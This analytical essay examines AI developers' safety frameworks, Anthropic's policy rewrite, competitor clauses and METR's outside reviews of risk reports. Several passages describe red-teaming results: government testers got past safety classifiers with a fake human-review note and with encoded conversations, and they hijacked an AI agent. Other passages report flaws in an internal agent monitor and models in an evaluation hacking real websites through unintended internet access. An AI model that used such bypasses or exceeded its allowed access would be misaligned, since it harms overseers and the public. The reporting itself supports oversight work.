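| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
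| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force |
| Overall assessment of risk | None required | A risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | A published roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |

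Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and a reference to cyberattacks from the policy, without explaining why in the new text. But it promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that were more effective and cost about the same. It also agreed to an outside review of its risk reports, but only for extremely capable models and only if it had heavily redacted a report.

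Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had proved too ambiguous to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. Second, the company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clear, and in the United States they had not. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had called its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

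These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would lead the field and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, since it supports what the company would want to do anyway. But that does not make it false, and GovAI's analysts, who disliked the new policy at first, came to accept most of it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used an exception to escape it, or dropped it openly, which was the option they preferred.

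Anthropic itself mentions that it could also have kept the promise to pause and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. That would have complied with the letter of the policy, and few outsiders would have noticed. Rewriting the policy openly was more honest. GovAI's analysts still regretted that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they suggested commitments it could easily have added, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

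The roadmap has at least given outsiders something to check against a date. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined, by 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own work, but it had described the goal as a research problem with only moderate odds of success, so completing it was more than a formality. The company has also revised the policy four more times, most recently in July, and publishes a marked-up copy that shows each change.

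### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky's post gives the most direct account of how a framework can distort the judgement it is meant to guide. He helped the evaluator METR devise such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite of its framework a month later. At the time, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds, on advanced weapons and automated AI research, within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required safeguards that quickly without pausing development, or nearly pausing it, potentially for years.

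So anyone at Anthropic who concluded that a model had crossed one of these lines would have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

Karnofsky's first-hand account of the pressure supports the premise that interests affect discretionary judgements. It is weaker evidence than a plain admission would be, because the pressure was one of his main arguments for a change he wanted. His assurance about the decisions is probably sincere, but it deserves less weight than it seems to, because he worked under the same pressure as his colleagues.

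Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the requirement that the company stop if it found a model dangerous. Staff would then have less reason to avoid that finding, and a risk report could simply describe the level of risk. I suspect many regulators would recognise the problem, because a severe automatic penalty discourages people from reporting whatever triggers it. But under the old policy an honest assessor could have stopped a dangerous model, at least on paper, while the new one leaves the company freer to go ahead despite the assessor's finding.

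The critics who replied to Karnofsky focused less on incentives than on what Anthropic had led people to believe. One wrote that its employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and had urged people to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. On this view, a promise that its maker can revise at will is not a commitment. The critic compared it to a website that promises never to pass on users' private messages, then amends its privacy policy and passes them on. The critic argued that it would be a poor defence for the website to say the promise was accurate when it was made.

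The critic had quoted earlier assurances from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Hubinger answered that he had been describing what the policy required at the time and had never claimed it could not change. The policy had always allowed revisions. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

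The promise got Anthropic to build safeguards that it might otherwise have neglected, and changing it took Karnofsky a year, so the critics go too far if they mean that a revisable promise is worthless. But they are right about the case that mattered most to them. The promise to pause was supposed to hold even when keeping it became very expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it once that became a real prospect. The same critic had long predicted that the company would drop its promise to protect weights against state-backed hackers before having to keep it, and says that employees had dismissed the warning. Karnofsky himself had doubted that the goal could be achieved quickly, and had assumed that companies would object to demands they could not meet. Anthropic appears to have promised something it did not know how to do. That looks more like overconfidence than bad faith, but it still misled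 people who relied on the promise.

### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

The old policy also had an exception for competitors' behaviour. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on track to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

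*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models. OpenAI's clause on competitors has the most conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Meta includes the comparison in its definition of danger, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft and Amazon are vaguer, and say only that they compare their models with other available tools.

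The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible, though limited. If a terrorist can already use a rival's unprotected model, adding filters to an equally capable model prevents little harm. The filters also cost the careful company money and may push customers towards its rival.

To apply the clause properly, though, a company has to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well the competitor protects it. Developers struggle to assess this for their own models, and they know even less about a rival's because companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. If a company overestimates the rival's model or underestimates its safeguards, the rival looks more dangerous and the company has a reason to spend less on safety. That stake in the answer makes the company a poor judge of it.

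Even a correct comparison may not justify lower safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's weaker model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Many attackers may just use the best-known model. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes more people to such advice. The risk of losing control of a model adds up similarly. Two models that each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster have a combined chance of 1.99 per cent.

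The problem gets worse when companies relax their safeguards one after another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies do this in turn, and each raises the total risk by 5 per cent of its current level. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk by 34 per cent. When companies judge their safeguards by comparison with one another's, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for all of them.

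Williams and colleagues analyse what the clauses permit and do not report that any company has used one. A company may never need to use one if it can change its policy instead. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards for future models and allowed the company to lower them if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards and calls for stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

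### What the scorecards measure

Anthropic is the best-documented case, partly because it explains itself at greater length than its competitors do. Three attempts to grade the industry show whether Anthropic is typical, but each measures something different.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside red teams, and looked for public evidence on each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

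Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything, so a zero does not show that a company broke its word. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and several of the signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The low scores mostly mean that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept their promises, because the White House never set up a way to check.

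Stelling and colleagues' grading of safety frameworks has the opposite limitation, because it covers only what companies promise. A company that combined the best existing promise on each of the 65 criteria would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made. Companies outside the five leading developers scored best on 16 of the criteria. They may take risk management more seriously, or they may find it easy to promise precautions that their weaker models will never require.

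Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had committed to updating its safety cases through red teaming and revised threat models, but its later framework says that it may update them if it considers this necessary. One of its thresholds had referred to AI progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, and now refers only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Neither company broke a rule by making these edits, but the weaker commitments make future breaches less likely. Unlike Anthropic, neither company gave a clear justification for its changes. Some of the changes may still reflect lessons the companies had learned, or may have had no effect on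 internal practice.

By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of them cited what competitors were doing. The index's seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

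I put more weight on the finding about pledges than on the grades, because anyone can check the pledges by comparing two versions of a published policy, while the grades depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

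### Short tests and late system cards

A developer can leave its framework unchanged but spend less time on the testing that the framework relies on. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. That may well be true of tests that software can grade, but it is less plausible for red teaming, in which people need time to think of new attacks.

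Safety documentation was also late or missing for two models that same spring. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

It is hard to say whether either company broke a promise. In its framework, OpenAI promises information about test results for "major deployments", but OpenAI decides which deployments are major. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework contains no commitment to publish system cards. Both companies had promised the White House to report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety, but only for models more powerful than the existing frontier, and the passages that Wang and colleagues took from that commitment set no deadline.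 A late system card can therefore comply with every written rule, even though it leaves the public using a model for weeks before outsiders can read how the company tested it.

Publishing safety evidence after a model's launch is also a better sign of commercial pressure than weakening a policy is. A company might have good reasons to revise a threshold it no longer considers useful, but it has few reasons, apart from the launch date, to publish its evidence late.

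### Releases withheld and training slowed

Developers have also been more cautious than their rules required. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, although its policy allowed a general release. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have sold the model more widely. The announcement did advertise the model's abilities, but Anthropic could have got much of the same publicity by publishing impressive results in a system card, and sold the model as well. This is decent evidence that the company will give up some income over a risk it takes seriously. But the restriction was Anthropic's choice, and another company with the same policy could have released the model to everyone.

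Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research is harder to interpret. In an earlier version of its prospectus, which Zinner quotes, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that people would report bad news more readily once it stopped triggering drastic consequences. He says the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at that point. Version 3.0 instead committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. The critics can point to the same facts, because the company reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy after removing most of the consequences attached to it.

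Three weeks after the declaration, Anthropic did slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he named commercial incentives as a cause of the race. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage announcing the delay. Amodei says that the company wanted better alignment and security for the weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

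Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

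In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since Amodei presents the delay as a new decision, not as something the policy required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, but wanting to slow down is much weaker evidence than postponing a training run.

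The delay could be seen as public relations. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement and was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies. Its share price jumped on the news, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. The company could also keep selling its existing models in the meantime.

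In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he also describes how caution can benefit a company. Responsible practices attract good staff, he says, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those competitors then become much more interested in that practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works as he describes, the public benefits whether a company is careful out of conviction or for the sake of its image, so we do not need to know its motive.

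However, caution improves a company's image only if people can see it, as they can when the company postpones a training run or reserves a model for selected partners. Hardly anyone outside the company can see whether its staff spent another week trying to get a model to show a dangerous ability, or how they settled an argument about an ambiguous result. Concern for its reputation gives a developer much less reason to be careful about those things, although judging whether a model is safe to release depends on them. Conduct like Anthropic's in November should therefore raise our confidence in its willingness to make sacrifices more than in its individual findings.

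The delay will be easier to assess in January. Amodei has said Anthropic will postpone training again if necessary. If the company publishes the security and alignment standard it is waiting to meet, outsiders will be able to judge whether it resumed training because it had met the standard or because the six weeks were up.

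## What outside reviewers found when they checked developers' conclusions

A developer's willingness to postpone a training run is weak evidence that it reads its own test results correctly. Checking whether it does requires someone outside the company to examine the evidence behind a particular finding. The evaluator METR has done this for Anthropic several times since October 2025. METR has repeatedly agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but found that Anthropic's argument did not always show this.

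A conclusion can be true even when the evidence for it is poor. If one model in ten were unsafe, a company that released every model untested would still be right nine times out of ten. Its record would look good, but no one could use it to foresee the unsafe model. A reviewer who confirms that a model was safe therefore shows that the decision to release it was right, but not necessarily that the method behind the decision was sound. The public needs the method to work because a guess that a model is safe is less likely to be right as models become more dangerous.

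### Two reviews of the risk of sabotage

METR's first review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk was low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, and on other non-public evidence that METR obtained in writing and in conversation. METR considered the redactions justified on balance.

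The second review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared five passages that it had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

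Anthropic did not have the evidence from those weeks of public use when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in March is therefore better evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe than that Anthropic had good reason to think so at the time. A few weeks without an incident are also weak evidence about rare events. A model that would cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting through its first four weeks without one. Public use is better evidence of what a model can do, because many people are trying to get impressive results from it.

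### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, in May 2026, examined Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on.

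According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, badly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. The sample size alone is a serious limitation, because even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had given the reassuring answer, up to 17 per cent of its researchers could have held the opposite view (at 95 per cent confidence). A minority that small could matter, since the first researchers to find that a model can do a colleague's job may well be a small minority.

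A larger survey would still depend on people judging their own work accurately, and METR pointed to its earlier research on how hard that is. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had actually taken 19 per cent longer. Overestimating the speedup in this way would make a model look more capable than it is and a risk assessment too cautious. But Anthropic's employees could also underestimate it, especially if they knew which answer would cause their employer less trouble.

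METR also found that one respondent had not answered a question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. Correcting this leaves 15 reassuring answers instead of 16, which raises the upper limit only from 17 to 18 per cent. The error favoured Anthropic's conclusion, as one would expect from an assessor with an interest in release, but one miscount is far too little to establish a pattern.

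A gap in Anthropic's reasoning was more important. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but METR argued that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could replace the researchers. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. As in March, some of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. METR expected Anthropic to change its public report in response to the review, and published a second assessment that took the expected changes into account.

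### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic's risk assessment centred on the possibility that METR said the company had missed. Anthropic's early-warning threshold was twice the earlier pace of AI progress. Faster research does no harm in itself, but it leaves people less time to assess each model before the next one arrives. A company can therefore cross the threshold while the immediate risk of a catastrophe is still low.

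In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said it was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold, SiliconANGLE reported.

METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

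METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", matched its best estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent short of two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. A reader could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.5 and thought that Anthropic had months to prepare. Anthropic measured the acceleration carefully but described it in the words that best suited a company below its threshold. Similarly, conclusions match results less often in company-sponsored drug trials than in other trials.

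Anthropic also gave METR the private report and let it publish the discrepancy, which a company determined to mislead the public would not have done. The wording probably came more from the temptation to stay on the convenient side of a threshold than from an intent to deceive.

The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An outside correction this late can improve the next risk report but cannot affect releases the company has already made.

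### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

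Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though it could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025, and the answer depended heavily on how it did the calculation:

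| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not doubts about which models belong in the comparison. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

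A careful outsider who tested all of Anthropic's released models but none of its internal ones would have reached a more reassuring answer than METR did. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

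METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed, but guessed that it accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Anthropic's researchers disagreed on the share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the figure is compatible with a twofold overall speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

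Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first. She calls the result very uncertain, but the calculation shows that even with an accurate survey of productivity, which METR doubts anyone has, reviewers would need several further assumptions to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold.

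### What the public could not read

METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

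Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Because of the redactions, METR's conclusion has a weakness similar to Anthropic's in February. It may well be true, but the published evidence does not establish it, since reasonable analyses of that evidence give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace. METR's judgement deserves more trust than a developer's because METR does not earn money from releases, but readers still cannot check its reasoning.

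Readers had lost much less from earlier redactions. In March, METR reviewed all five passages that Anthropic had withheld and thought that publishing them would have harmed the company without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The evidence about acceleration is different because readers could use the same numbers to judge how dangerous the situation is and to learn how to build better models quickly. Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding them, since publishing ways to speed up progress could make the race worse, but withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead.

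Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access as the answer to this problem. Outsiders see what the company cannot publish, then share their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. This worked for the August report, because METR could say publicly that the private estimate was closer to the threshold than readers would have guessed. It worked less well for the acceleration study, where much of the evidence stayed hidden.

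### Flaws that government testers found

METR mostly tested arguments. Government testers have also attacked the safeguards themselves, which produces results that are much harder to dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this work by agreement with developers, and in September 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI described fixes they had made as a result.

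Anthropic gave the two institutes early versions of its classifiers. The testers got past a classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, by encoding conversations so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic fixed the first weakness and redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to the second, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

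The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company launched ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes and some to further training of the classifiers. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and acts on a user's behalf. The flaws looked useless at first, but CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. However, CAISI found them after OpenAI had released the product, too late to affect the release decision.

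In each of these cases, the developer's own testing missed a weakness that an outsider proved was there by getting past the safeguards. A company that relied on its own tests alone would have been overconfident in its safeguards. The developers also responded well to criticism in these cases, but the accounts come from the developers themselves, who have little reason to publicise a flaw they left unfixed.

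Developers' fixes also need checking. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### A small sample of willing companies

METR's reviews are better evidence about Anthropic than about the industry. In all four reviews described here, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of catastrophic risk. Even if the reviews were independent tests, that record would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a developer being wrong up to 53 per cent of the time. They were not independent, since two concerned the same model and the same evaluator carried out all four. The reviewers also had no catastrophe, or many years without one,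 against which to check their own conclusions.

The terms of a review can affect which findings the public sees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a developer holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed and cannot tell whether it blocked others.

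These three reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report. People who check a company's documents can find a bad argument, but they will probably miss a problem that the company has not noticed. Anthropic's August report contains an example. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, models in one of the company's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review, after similar trouble at OpenAI. A METR reviewer reading an earlier risk report could not have known to ask about it.

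Other developers have also allowed outside reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR also lists Amazon as a partner in such pilots. It does not list xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index.

Companies that invite outside review are probably more careful than those that do not, so the reviews may make the industry look better than it is. The reviews can also make open companies look worse than their competitors. The public knows about Anthropic's miscounted survey answer and its generous wording in August because Anthropic gave METR the documents. A company that has never shared such documents may have made the same mistakes, or much larger ones, without outsiders knowing.

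## What makes an outside assessor independent

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic invited it in, decided what it could read and, for one review, could have stopped it from publishing. Whether METR is independent depends on which of these facts one cares about, so it helps to ask five questions: who selects the assessor, who pays it, what it may see, who controls publication, and whether its verdict can stop a release.

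A developer that selects its assessor can pick a lenient one, and an assessor that needs the fee may soften its findings to get the next contract. Even an honest assessor can miss problems if it has poor access. If the developer controls publication, the public may hear only the favorable findings. And if the assessor cannot stop a release, the developer can release the model despite an alarming report.

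### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how assessors are selected and paid comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many industrial plants to have regular environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried another system with the state's pollution regulator, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

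Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of these auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

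Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Engineers who measured again found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. This was true even of auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so the false reports did not come from a lack of skill. The plants' pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

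These figures also show that a pass was weak evidence of compliance. Out of every 100 plants, the old auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A plant that passed therefore had at least a 56 per cent chance of being over the limit, compared with 59 per cent for a plant that nobody had audited.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please the plant, but it does not give the auditor a reason to work hard. The repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus may have done so. Both were possible because a second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney. A second tester can also repeat a jailbreak or rerun an automated test on the same snapshot of a model, so a regulator could copy the Gujarat design quite closely for that kind of work. But nobody can check in the same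 way whether a model would help a well-funded team invent a new weapon.

### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's and S&P, have a task closer to the developers', because they judge how likely a borrower is to default in the future. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P made the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. When S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

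Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. But the agencies were clearly too generous during the mortgage boom of the 2000s. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees explain only part of this, because the agencies also had poor models of what would happen if house prices fell nationwide.

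*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings of the two established agencies rose and became worse at predicting default. Competition might be expected to improve ratings, since an agency with a bad reputation should lose customers. But the paying customers wanted high ratings, and competition gave them another agency to use.

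In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to some securities, much as Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law required a study instead, and most issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

### A contractor, a non-profit and a government institute

A developer that wants an outside opinion can hire a contractor to test a model before release. In the biggest arrangement of this kind, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 as the first evaluator that would work inside the company, attacking its newest models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

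Even if Anthropic's whole share of $200 million a year went to Accenture as fees, it would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. The commercial relationship is a bigger worry, because Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a damaging finding about Claude would be awkward for a firm that has built so much on it. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but neither was available yet.

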